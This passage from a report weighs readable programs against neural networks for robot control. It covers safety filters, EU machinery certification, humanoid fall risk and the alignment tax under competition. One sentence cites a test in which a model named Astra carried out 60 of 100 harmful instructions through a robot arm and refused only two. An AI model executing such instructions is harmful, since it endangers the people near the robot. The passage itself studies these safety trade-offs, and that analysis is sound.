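where $d$ is the distance to the wall. The filter calculates what $v$ and $d$ would be after the network's next command. If the condition would still hold, the command goes through, and otherwise the filter brakes. Braking always works, because the previous check established that the robot could still stop. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore stays safe whatever the network does, and an assessor needs to read only a few lines of code.

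The proof depends on accurate measurements and an accurate model, so the perception gap now weakens the safety guarantee. With $a = 2$ m/s² and $v = 1$ m/s, the robot needs 25 cm to stop. If its sensor overestimates the distance by 10 cm, the filter may start braking only 15 cm from the wall, and the robot will hit it at about 0.6 m/s. A wet floor that weakens the brakes would have a similar effect.

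Filters can also reduce performance by stopping movements that would have been fine. The filter on Chuang and colleagues' robot hand prevented most drops but also lowered the success rate. That filter was itself a network, so its benefit was shown by testing rather than proved. In Cai and colleagues' trials, a built-in safety stop could end an attempt to fold thin cloth because the gripper had touched the table.

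The larger weakness is that a filter covers only the dangers its author listed. In a simulated kitchen, Astra was watching an egg and correctly decided to turn off the burner, but did so about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and it burned. A filter against collisions would have approved every movement. Deliberate misuse is a similar problem. Cai and colleagues cite the RoboHarm test, in which Astra carried out 60 of 100 harmful instructions with a robot arm and refused only two.

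### Has the cost shrunk or moved?

One argument that hybrids shrink the cost is that the network's job can be narrow. An engineer who knows that a network chose the foothold badly, or that a grasp was 1 cm too high, has a much smaller problem than one who faces a single network that maps images to torques. The opaque part can also be temporary. When Astra first used URAI to put a block into a bowl on a real robot, it wrote a script that it reused in the next two trials. The first trial took 731 output tokens, and the others took 182 and 417. In COAP, the opaque part is entirely temporary, because language models made the decisions during development and none remain in the finished policy.

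Critics can reply that the decisions that move into the network often matter most. In URAI, people can read every tool, but most of the difference between failing and succeeding at the block swap came from choices that aren't written in the code. People can understand those choices only afterwards, from a log. Replacing the language model can also change the robot's policy while the readable code stays the same. With the same tools, Opus 5.5 made 3.5 motion calls per episode and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 10.

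One way to decide between these views is to ask what would still be true if the network produced the worst possible output. A robot with a limited correction would stay within 5 mm of its target, if the model of the controller is right. One with a braking filter would stop before the wall. The racing drone would respect its motor limits but could still fly into a gate, and URAI's arm would avoid the table but could put the wrong object in the wrong place. When one network supervises another, almost nothing is certain beyond the robot's built-in stops.

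The hybrids with the most rigorous guarantees either give the network a small role or guarantee only modest properties. Those that regain the most performance on difficult tasks mostly move the opacity to another part of the system. How much that matters depends on why someone wanted a program. A developer who wants to find and repair faults gains a lot from readable tools and logs, even when a language model chooses among the tools. An assessor who must rule out an injury can rely only on guarantees that hold for every output of the network.

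## Do machinery safety rules favour structured controllers?

European machinery rules favour simple, structured logic for the parts of a robot that protect people, but they barely restrict how the robot does its task. A factory can usually run a neural policy if a separate, certified system can stop the robot, because most of the legal duties apply to the safety function. This arrangement fails when stopping is itself dangerous, as with a humanoid that falls over without power, or when the task creates a hazard that no separate device can detect.

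### From a hazard to a certified stop

Suppose a company builds a cell in which a robot arm moves heavy boxes, and people sometimes walk in. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, requires the company to start with a risk assessment. The company must define how people will use the cell, including foreseeable misuse, then list the hazards and estimate how likely and how severe an injury would be. It must remove hazards by design where possible, protect people from those that remain, and only then rely on warnings and training.

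A slower arm would be less dangerous, but suppose the job requires a speed of one metre per second. The company therefore adds a safety function that slows the arm when somebody approaches and stops it if they keep coming.

ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, bases the required reliability on how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they can get out of the way. These factors determine a required *performance level* from a to e. For example, a serious injury, rare exposure and little chance of escape give level d.

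| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

IEC 61508, a broader standard for electronic safety systems, has a similar scale, and level d corresponds to its "safety integrity level 2". ISO 10218, revised in 2025, applies these ideas to industrial robots and their cells.

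The company now adds up the failure rates of the parts. If the laser scanner has 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the safety controller 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ and the motor drives 2.0 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is within level d. These figures cover random hardware faults. A programming mistake is present in every copy from the first day, so the standards instead prescribe how engineers specify, write, review and test safety software.

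The scanner must also detect people early enough. A simplified version of the usual calculation is

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + d_s + C$$

where $v_h$ is a person's walking speed (1.6 m/s by convention), $v_r$ is the arm's speed, $T_r$ is the reaction time of the scanner and controller, $T_s$ is the time the arm takes to brake, $d_s$ is the distance it covers while braking, and $C$ allows for outstretched hands and measurement errors. Suppose that $T_r$ is 0.1 seconds, $C$ is 0.9 m, and the arm brakes from 1 m/s in 0.4 seconds over 0.2 m. The distance is then 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.0 m. At 0.25 m/s the arm brakes in 0.1 seconds, and about 1.3 m is enough. If the arm starts to slow when a person is 2.3 m away, it will have reached the lower speed by the time they are 1.3 m away. The decision logic is short:

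```
if nearest_distance < 1.3: stop()
elif nearest_distance < 2.3: limit_speed(0.25)
```

Finally, the company tests the real cell. Engineers measure the stopping time with the heaviest load, disconnect one channel at a time to check that the arm still stops, and record the results. The company then declares that the cell meets the law and attaches the CE mark. An outside body doesn't always have to approve the machine, although people often use the phrase "certified robot".

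This safety function is a tiny programmatic policy, and it reduces performance because a laser scanner can't distinguish a person from a trolley. If trolleys stop the arm ten times an hour for 20 seconds each time, the cell loses almost 6% of its working time. A camera with a neural network might recognise the trolleys and let the arm continue, so companies also have a reason to want learned safety functions.

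### European law on learned safety functions

The clearest legal advantage for structured logic comes from the Machinery Regulation's two-part list of products that need special assessment. Manufacturers of ordinary person detectors and safety controllers, which are in one part, can assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way to comply, for all the relevant requirements. Outside assessment is compulsory for products in the other part, which includes safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The same protective stop can therefore take more time and money to bring to market if it relies on machine learning.

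These rules apply from 20 January 2027. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, manufacturers get no transition period in which they can choose between the old and new rules. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry associations asked for a delay because they feared people would interpret some requirements differently, but lawmakers kept the date.

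The associations were worried because "self-evolving" can be read broadly. The phrase seems to describe a system that keeps learning after sale. The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that most machine-learning models have fixed parameters once deployed, but argues that such a model could still count as self-evolving if its training lets it adapt its behaviour to new inputs. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* repeats this view. An assessor's opinion isn't law, but it matters to a manufacturer who needs an assessor's approval.

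On either reading, whether a controller is included depends on how its behaviour arises and whether that behaviour can change, not on whether people can read it. A ten-leaf decision tree copied from a network is readable, but the broad reading might include it because it is a product of machine learning. A stop routine that a coding agent wrote and engineers then froze probably falls outside the category, even if it is badly written.

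The European Commission's guide to the regulation may settle the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that four chapters were available by November 2026, but the drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions.

The disadvantage for learned functions may also be temporary. A product can be placed in the stricter part of the list because harmonised standards are lacking or because it is unclear how to assess its risks. The Commission can move a category to the less strict part as standards and assessment methods improve.

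### The AI Act after the digital omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second full set of requirements for AI safety components in machines that need outside assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, removed most of this overlap when it came into force on 27 July 2026. Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

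KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, describes the change in *Digital Omnibus on AI* as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time. Parliament had wanted to treat all the product laws on the AI Act's list this way, but the final text did so only for machinery, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

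Between January 2027 and August 2028, a learned safety function will need outside assessment, but its manufacturer may not yet have to meet specific requirements on matters such as training data. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) stresses that the general safety requirements still apply in full. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act. Before lawmakers adopted the final text, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised companies without harmonised standards to assess risks against current technical standards, and to consider the state of science and technology to limit their liability. That advice probably favours established sensors and logic, because a familiar design is easier to defend after an accident.

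Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake doesn't engage. The driver has no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

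The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this. Self-evolving machines must be able to record data on the safety decisions of their software, and manufacturers must keep these data for a year. But the data serve only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. The regulation gives the driver no right to see them. A log also doesn't make a network's decision understandable, although it might show that the camera was working and the network missed the person.

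### Why a learned safety function is hard to prove

The performance levels show how much evidence a learned detector would need. If a person enters the cell once an hour and the detector misses one person in 10,000, it has one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours. If an assessor applies the same target to missed people as to broken parts, that is 100 times the maximum rate for level d.

Testing alone can hardly establish the required rate. If the detector misses each person with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of no misses in $n$ entries is $(1-p)^n$. For that chance to fall to 5%, $n$ must be about $3/p$. With $p = 10^{-6}$, the developer needs three million entries without a miss, or about 340 years of testing in one cell. A fleet of robots or a good simulator could provide the entries faster, but those entries would also have to represent the clothing, lighting and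 postures found in real factories. A readable program that calls the same network has the same problem, because the network makes the perception error.

ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, discuss the difficulty in technical report TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards published in an identical edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report explains that engineers can show that a model meets safety requirements when they understand the scientific relationship behind it. When the phenomenon is too complex for that, the evidence is much harder to produce. Braking distance is an example of the first case, since a few measurements and an equation describe it. Recognising a crouching person behind a box is closer to the second. The report adds that continued learning undermines earlier tests, because the system's behaviour moves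 away from what engineers tested.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), does not rule out AI in safety functions. It covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function for equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The third would include a coding agent that writes a stop routine, so even if the code were frozen, an assessor would still ask how it was produced and checked.

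The report offers guidance rather than requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for all three uses, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page. TS 22440 was still in development in spring 2026, and comments on a committee draft of its third part, which gives examples, closed on 11 April (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*). Until such requirements exist, a developer who wants a learned safety function has to negotiate much of the evidence with an assessor, while the developer of a laser scanner can follow a well-known procedure.

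### A neural policy behind the stop

These rules allow the arm in the example to use a neural policy to move boxes. The distance calculation depends on the arm's speed, braking and load, not on how the policy decides where to put a box. If the safety controller enforces the speed limit and can stop the motors by itself, the company can replace a program with a vision-language-action model and keep the same protective stop. It would still need to check that the risk assessment covers every movement the model could make within those limits.

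The law largely supports this separation. When a machine contains a learned safety function, compulsory outside assessment covers only that system. Under the digital omnibus, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance is not a safety component. Retraining the task policy after sale wouldn't normally count as a "substantial modification", because that term covers only unplanned changes that increase risk enough to require new protective measures.

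Some duties extend to the rest of the controller. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep self-evolving machines within a defined "task and movement space". A safety controller can easily check the movement space by comparing each joint angle with a limit. The task is harder to enforce. An arm that puts a box on the wrong shelf may never leave its permitted space, and a separate monitor would need information about the job to detect the mistake.

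Another requirement, in a section on ergonomics, comes closest to demanding readable policies. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such machines to tell operators, in a way they understand, what the machine is going to do and why. A program can display its current step and the condition that triggered it. A neural policy could show its planned path, but a language model's explanation might not match the real cause of the movement. Still, a display or a signal would probably satisfy the requirement, so it's a weak reason to accept a large loss of performance.

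### When stopping makes the robot fall

An industrial arm has brakes that hold it still when the power is off, but a humanoid has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall.

Treat the robot as a rigid pole of length $L = 1.7$ m that topples from upright without slipping. Its top hits the floor at

$$v = \sqrt{3gL} \approx 7 \text{ m/s}$$

which is 28 times the reduced speed of the arm in the cell. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.25 seconds. If the safety system takes 0.1 seconds to cut the power and a person keeps walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the person covers about 2.2 m before it lands. The system must therefore act when they are at least 3.9 m away, almost twice the arm's 2.0 m, and that leaves no allowance for measurement errors. An unexpected power failure gives no warning, so people would always have to stay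 out of the robot's reach when it falls.

The Machinery Regulation requires that machines be stable enough not to fall and that a power failure not create a hazardous situation. It allows a machine to keep its motors powered during an operational stop if the controller monitors the stopped state, and an emergency stop can trigger protective movements. A humanoid could therefore kneel or sit before switching off, using a battery reserved for that purpose.

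But if a manufacturer relies on a learned balance controller to prevent injury by lowering the robot to the ground, the controller is arguably performing a safety function and may need outside assessment. The digital omnibus supports a similar conclusion under the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if its main job is automation.

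This is the strongest case for a structured controller, because engineers could try to write a short kneeling routine and analyse it with a physics model. However, ANYmal and Spot both fell less often once their controllers included learned components. A manufacturer might have to choose between a controller that is easier to explain and one that prevents more falls.

Even Spot's engineered controller, which went hundreds of hours between falls, was far from meeting the usual targets. If it falls once every 300 hours and only one fall in a thousand hits a person, the rate of dangerous falls is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than three times the limit for level d. The comparison is rough, because the performance levels measure equipment failures and many falls have other causes. But it shows that structure alone wouldn't be enough to certify a balance controller.

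Older standards don't fully cover mobile robots that balance. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It was still a committee draft in June 2026, so its requirements could change. It applies only to industrial workplaces from which the public is kept out, so it doesn't cover humanoids in homes.

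In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the working group, says the central problem is how to design safety systems for machines that can lose stability. Until the group agrees on a solution, manufacturers can avoid much of the problem by using a wheeled base that stays upright without power or by keeping people away from the robot. Both options let them use a neural policy for the task, but keeping people away gives up one of the main reasons for building a humanoid.

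### When the task is the hazard

Stopping a robot also offers little protection when the danger comes from what it is holding or doing. A slow arm can still cut someone if it holds a knife. An arm that stops while pressing a person against a table may keep them trapped, and if it stops while pouring hot oil, the oil may keep flowing. The draft standard for balancing robots excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as acids and molten metal, so it won't resolve the most serious of these cases.

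The company can often still isolate the hazard. It could keep the knife in a powered sheath that opens only when a scanner detects nobody nearby, or use a gripper that springs closed so that it holds the load if the power fails. These measures add small pieces of checkable logic or hardware around the task policy, which can remain a neural network.

The separation fails when only the task policy has the information needed to avoid harm. Suppose a kitchen robot must decide whether a pan is too hot to hand to someone. If a temperature sensor can lock the gripper, a conventional safety function can handle the decision. If the robot has to infer the heat from steam and from what it cooked earlier, the assessor has to examine the policy that makes the inference. A short program would be easier to examine than a vision-language-action model, but only if its inputs were reliable. The COAP library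 is long, and many other code policies depend on neural networks for perception. In those systems, a task policy written as code would have very little of what makes the two-line stop rule easy to certify.

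## Will developers pay the cost if competitors do not?

Developers will probably accept a small loss of performance when readable code saves them more on testing, repairs or liability than the loss costs them. A large loss is hard to sustain while competitors avoid it, unless a rule applies to everyone. Figure and Tesla have both replaced large amounts of hand-written code with neural networks, while conventional methods are still used in factories and warehouses, partly because they are cheap and reliable. None of these choices shows clearly whether a company will give up performance for safety.

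### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers call this kind of cost an *alignment tax*, meaning the extra cost, or the lost capability, of building an AI system so that it does what people intend. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. If aligning a system destroys all of its performance, the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. Most cases should fall in between. In *AI alignment landscape*, a map of the work needed for AI to go well, Paul Christiano (2019) distinguishes two ways of dealing with them. Companies and governments can become willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it.

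*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates lost performance from development expense and launch delays. The interpretability tax is a performance tax in this sense, at least when the program is required for safety. Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computation needed to make up for the lost performance. If a model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. For a robot, the natural equivalent is extra robot time. A program that moves 10% fewer boxes than a network needs 1/0.9 times as much robot time to move the same number, which is a tax of about 11%.

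Programs can be quicker to develop and approve. A coding agent developed the charger program in *ACE-CaP-0* in only a few hours, and European rules will soon make learned safety functions slower to approve than conventional ones.

An alignment tax can also be negative. Human evaluators preferred InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to an ordinary GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. That kind of alignment made the product better, so customers had no reason to resist it.

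A high tax adds little to the total cost of a system if it applies to only a small part of the work. In one of Leike's examples, alignment work would normally cost 1% of a new system's development budget, so a tax of 1,000% on that work would raise its cost to only 11% of the budget. Similarly, a company can restrict a robot's protective stop to two lines of code with little loss of performance, even if the same restriction on everything the robot does would reduce performance too much.

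### Why competition might stop anyone paying

Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market can't afford a significant alignment tax unless somebody enforces a standard on all of them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain in more detail how competition can reduce spending on safety. Together, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

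1. Building a system the safer way costs performance, money or time.
2. Customers can compare performance and price, but find safety hard to judge, and some of the harm falls on people who aren't customers.
3. A developer that pays for safety therefore loses business to rivals that don't.
4. No developer can keep losing business indefinitely.
5. Nothing forces every rival to pay.

Developers will therefore not accept a significant loss of performance if their competitors do not, even if they would all prefer a market in which everyone did. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem.

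Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market. He gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Those competitors gained more users, although Leike warns that the products also differed in other ways.

The third premise is weaker for robots than for language models. Leike notes that customers who reach a model over the internet can switch supplier very cheaply. A warehouse that has installed an arm, trained its staff and completed a risk assessment can't switch so easily. Askell and colleagues, who present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios, also concede that being first to market may not be worth much, since later companies can learn from the first one's mistakes.

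The second premise isn't always true either. Drug companies also gain from launching early, yet they don't generally race to sell unsafe products. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of a safety failure. But removing competitors would not solve the whole problem because, as Leike points out, a less capable product is worth less to customers even when there is no alternative.

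### A warehouse cell

A small model shows when these pressures change a company's decision. Suppose a firm runs robot cells in other companies' warehouses and charges for each box moved. It can use a program or a network for the task, behind the same certified stop. Without rivals, the firm does better with the program if

$$A + R + L > m\,h\,(q_N - q_P)$$

Here $A$, $R$ and $L$ are what the program saves each year on assurance (testing and safety evidence), repairs and liability. On the right, $m$ is the profit from one more box, $h$ is the working hours in a year, and $q_N$ and $q_P$ are the boxes the network and the program successfully move per hour.

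All the numbers that follow are invented. The network makes 300 attempts an hour and succeeds in 96% of them, which is 288 boxes. The program makes 280 attempts and succeeds in 95%, which is 266. The cell runs for 6,000 hours a year, and each extra box earns 10 cents. The program therefore costs the firm

$$0.10 \times 6{,}000 \times 22 = \$13{,}200$$

a year in lost profit. If it saves \$5,000 on assurance, \$8,000 on repairs and \$2,000 on liability, the firm is \$1,800 better off with the program, despite moving almost 8% fewer boxes.

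Now suppose a rival runs similar cells, each contract is worth \$60,000 a year in profit, and a customer is 10 percentage points more likely to leave if the other firm's cells are faster. The slower firm then loses an expected \$6,000 a year per contract, and the faster one gains it. The table shows the firm's yearly profit compared with what it would earn if both firms used programs.

| The firm's choice | Rival uses a program | Rival uses a network |
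|---|---|---|
| Program | \$0 | −\$6,000 |
| Network | +\$4,200 | −\$1,800 |
| Network, with a \$5,000 safety charge | −\$800 | −\$6,800 |

Without the charge, a firm does better with a network whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both firms adopt networks, and each is \$1,800 worse off than if both had kept their programs.

Trusting the rival doesn't help if the firms choose only once. If the rival uses a program with probability $p$, the firm's expected gain from choosing the network is

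$$4{,}200\,p - 1{,}800\,(1-p) + 6{,}000\,(1-p) = 4{,}200$$

for every value of $p$. Real firms choose repeatedly, which Askell and colleagues expect to make cooperation easier, because each firm can build trust and respond when the other breaks an agreement.

In the last row of the table, a shared rule makes a network \$5,000 a year more expensive, for example by requiring extra testing. The program then becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, and both firms can use one without losing customers. Any added cost above \$4,200 a year would be enough. A liability law could have the same effect if networks caused \$5,000 more uncompensated harm to other people each year than programs did, because the firms would then have to pay for that harm.

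Many safety rules would not change whether developers choose readable code or a network. A rule requiring a certified stop can protect people, but the stop costs the same whichever policy moves the boxes. A rule that charges for harm could even favour the network. This might happen with walking robots if the learned controller falls less often.

An industry can also set its own rules. Askell and colleagues cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects nuclear plants and is generally considered more successful than a similar programme in the American chemicals industry. They suggest this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties.

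Narrowing the performance gap can work as well as enforcing the restriction. If a coding agent improved the program by eight boxes an hour, the lost profit would fall to \$8,400, and the firm would again choose the program even if customers reacted to the remaining difference as strongly as before. The result also depends on the other numbers. For example, if customers hardly noticed a difference of 22 boxes an hour, the firm would never have abandoned the program.

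### Companies that replaced code with networks

*Introducing Helix 02*, published in early 2026 by Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, reports that a neural network with 10 million parameters replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The network handles balance and coordination, and sends commands to the joints a thousand times a second. Figure trained it in simulation to follow human movements, using more than 1,000 hours of motion data and over 200,000 parallel environments.

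Figure describes the change as a gain in capability. Conventional humanoids often use a state machine to switch between separate controllers for walking and handling objects, so the robot must walk, stop, steady itself and then reach. Figure considers these handovers slow and brittle. Its robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute sequence of 61 actions, closing a drawer with its hip and lifting the dishwasher door with its foot. The dishes were plastic, and The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure gave no error rate and didn't disclose how many attempts the video took.

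Tesla made a similar change to its driver-assistance software. According to the release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (2024), one network for driving on city streets replaced "over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". Fortune (2024) also reported that the new version replaced hand-coded rules with a network that turns camera images into driving commands. Electrek had heard from Tesla's internal test fleet that the car drove more smoothly in some situations and worse in others.

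Fortune's account suggests another reason for the change. Once a network makes the driving decisions, progress depends mainly on how fast the company can train it, and Tesla had set aside \$10 billion for AI training and computing that year. Engineers no longer have to write a rule for each new situation. That saved a lot of work in 2024, but coding agents have since made rules much easier to write.

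Both companies face strong competitors, and both gave up code, as the argument predicts. But neither company describes the change as sacrificing safety for speed. The code may also have offered less assurance than one would expect from a program. Figure's C++ was even longer than the COAP library, so nobody could keep it all in mind. In the model, a program like this would have small values of $A$ and $R$, so a company would lose little by abandoning it.

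Other companies have replaced only part of their engineered software. Boston Dynamics, for example, added a learned component to Spot before it used learning for whole movements on Atlas.

### The case for keeping conventional engineering

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that companies will need conventional methods for some time. He points out that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train large vision-language models. The largest reported set of robot data, which pairs video with motor commands, covered about one year.

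Goldberg considers four ways to close this gap:

- People can steer robots by remote control, but this is slow and takes skill.
- Simulation works well for flying and walking. It is unreliable for handling objects, where tiny errors in friction or shape can decide whether a robot drops a glass.
- YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't yet recover precise finger movements from it.
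- Robots already at work could record what they do. However, most industrial robots repeat nearly identical movements, such as welding car bodies, so their data have little variety.

Goldberg's solution is to deploy robots that do one useful job with varied objects, then expand to related jobs as the data accumulate. Those robots must be reliable enough to sell before the data exist. He would therefore combine learning with established methods for geometry, motion planning and feedback control, which engineers can test and repair module by module. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, sorts parcels this way. Its machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people help when that happens. In four years, they sorted over 100 million parcels and collected 22 years of data.

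If Goldberg is right, conventional code is worth the lost performance because it gets a robot into paid work sooner. Companies would then use it even if they didn't care about safety. Data from each working robot can also train a better network, so conventional code may help learned systems replace it. Goldberg accepts that learned systems will eventually overtake engineered ones, and mainly disputes how soon.

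His estimate of 100,000 years assumes that companies keep collecting about one year of data per year. If that rate doubled annually, the total after $n$ years would be $2^n - 1$, which passes 100,000 in year 17. Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models. But his practical argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a company that needs reliable robots today can't wait even 17 years.

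Many of Goldberg's colleagues put more weight on data. In 2025, he moderated a debate on whether the future of robotics would be written "in code or in data". Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT CSAIL argued for data-driven approaches, according to the lab's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*.

Competition has not forced every self-driving company to abandon engineered modules. Tesla moved to a single network, but Goldberg reports that Waymo, which runs robot taxis in several American cities, combines learning with conventional engineering. Some of his information is second-hand, and his stake in Ambi gives him a commercial interest in the argument.

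Factories still use programs because a fixed sequence of movements can be enough for repetitive work. A robot that makes the same weld on every car doesn't need to interpret a new scene each time. A network might do the job equally well, but it would add training and testing without increasing output. In the model, $q_N - q_P$ is zero or negative, and the company chooses the program without losing performance.

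### Money and machines in 2026

Investors have become much keener on robots since Goldberg worried about their patience. The investment firm F-Prime Capital reports that robotics companies raised \$22.1 billion in 2025 and expects them to raise \$60.7 billion in 2026, most of it in a handful of very large deals (Faisal, 2026, *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion*). Venture capital for start-ups alone reached \$9.9 billion in the third quarter, up from \$4.3 billion a year earlier (Institutional Investor, 2026, *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*).

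This money could make developers more or less willing to accept the interpretability tax. A company with several years of funding can afford to lose some sales while it tests its robots properly. But large investments raise the reward for leading the market, and Askell and colleagues expect close competition between leaders to make cooperation on safety harder.

Deployment is growing more slowly than some sales claims suggest. Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research estimate reported by HumanoidMegaHub, an industry news site. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Humanoid alone claims 34,000 advance orders for its wheeled robots.

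None of these totals separates robots that run programs from robots that run networks. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon has put a 62-billion-parameter model on 500 robots. This shows that large learned models have reached commercial use, but not how much conventional code they replaced.

Robot rental prices show how much lost performance would matter to a customer. *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026) describes Digit, a humanoid that has worked at a bearing factory in South Carolina since early 2025 and has moved over 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. Agility Robotics, which makes Digit and rents it out, assumes a price of about \$8,500 a month in its investor documents and compares this with human labour at about \$30 an hour. Beer, who works for an investment firm, discounts these numbers because Agility published them while preparing to list its shares.

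At those prices, a robot that works as fast as a person pays for itself after

$$\frac{8{,}500}{30} \approx 283$$

hours a month. A robot that does 10% less work per hour needs 315 hours. One eight-hour shift on 21 working days provides only 168 hours, so either robot would need most of a second shift, and the slower one would need about 32 more hours each month. A customer running two full shifts, or 336 hours, could still afford the slower robot, but its saving would fall from about \$1,580 a month to about \$570. A 10% performance tax would therefore take almost two-thirds of the customer's gain, even though no other robot maker appears in the calculation. The competitor in this case is a person.

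### How well robots test the argument

Robots are in some ways a useful test of whether developers will accept lower performance when competitors do not. People can count how many boxes a robot cell moves and how often it stops, so the performance lost by restricting control to a program is easier to measure than the performance lost by making a language model honest. The competitors are real companies with products to sell, and customers can compare a robot's output with a worker's known wage.

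However, robot makers have unusually strong incentives to give up some performance for safety. A dropped parcel is visible, a crushed hand leads to a claim, and an insurer can raise the premium of a company whose robots injure people. These pressures are much weaker for an AI system whose harms are diffuse, delayed or too large for the company to compensate. Even if robot makers readily adopted safer designs, other AI developers might still refuse. Evidence that robot makers refuse would be more informative, because companies that won't give up performance when failures are visible and insured are unlikely to do so when they aren't.

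So far, neither kind of evidence is clear. A factory that keeps its welding program may be doing so to save money, and a company that adopts a network may be making its robot safer as well as faster. The motive would be clear only if a company measured a program and a network on the same job, found that the network earned more before any safety costs, and then explained its choice. Figure's announcement doesn't include such a comparison, and neither do the Tesla release notes that Electrek quotes.

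Readable code may also provide the wrong kind of safety for testing whether developers will pay for alignment. In a comment on Christiano's map, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes that the alignment tax there covers only making a system try to do what people want, not making it competent. A robot that misses a mug because its camera is badly calibrated lacks competence, and customers will pay to fix that even if they don't care about alignment. Most of the repairs that make programs attractive in robotics improve competence in this way, so a company's willingness to buy them is weak evidence of whether it would pay to keep a very capable system under human control.

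Coding agents complicate the test further. On the simulated RoboDojo tasks, COAP outscored every purely learned policy on the leaderboard. If a similar advantage appeared on real robots, companies would adopt programs for those tasks because they worked better, and their choice would not show whether they would have accepted worse performance.
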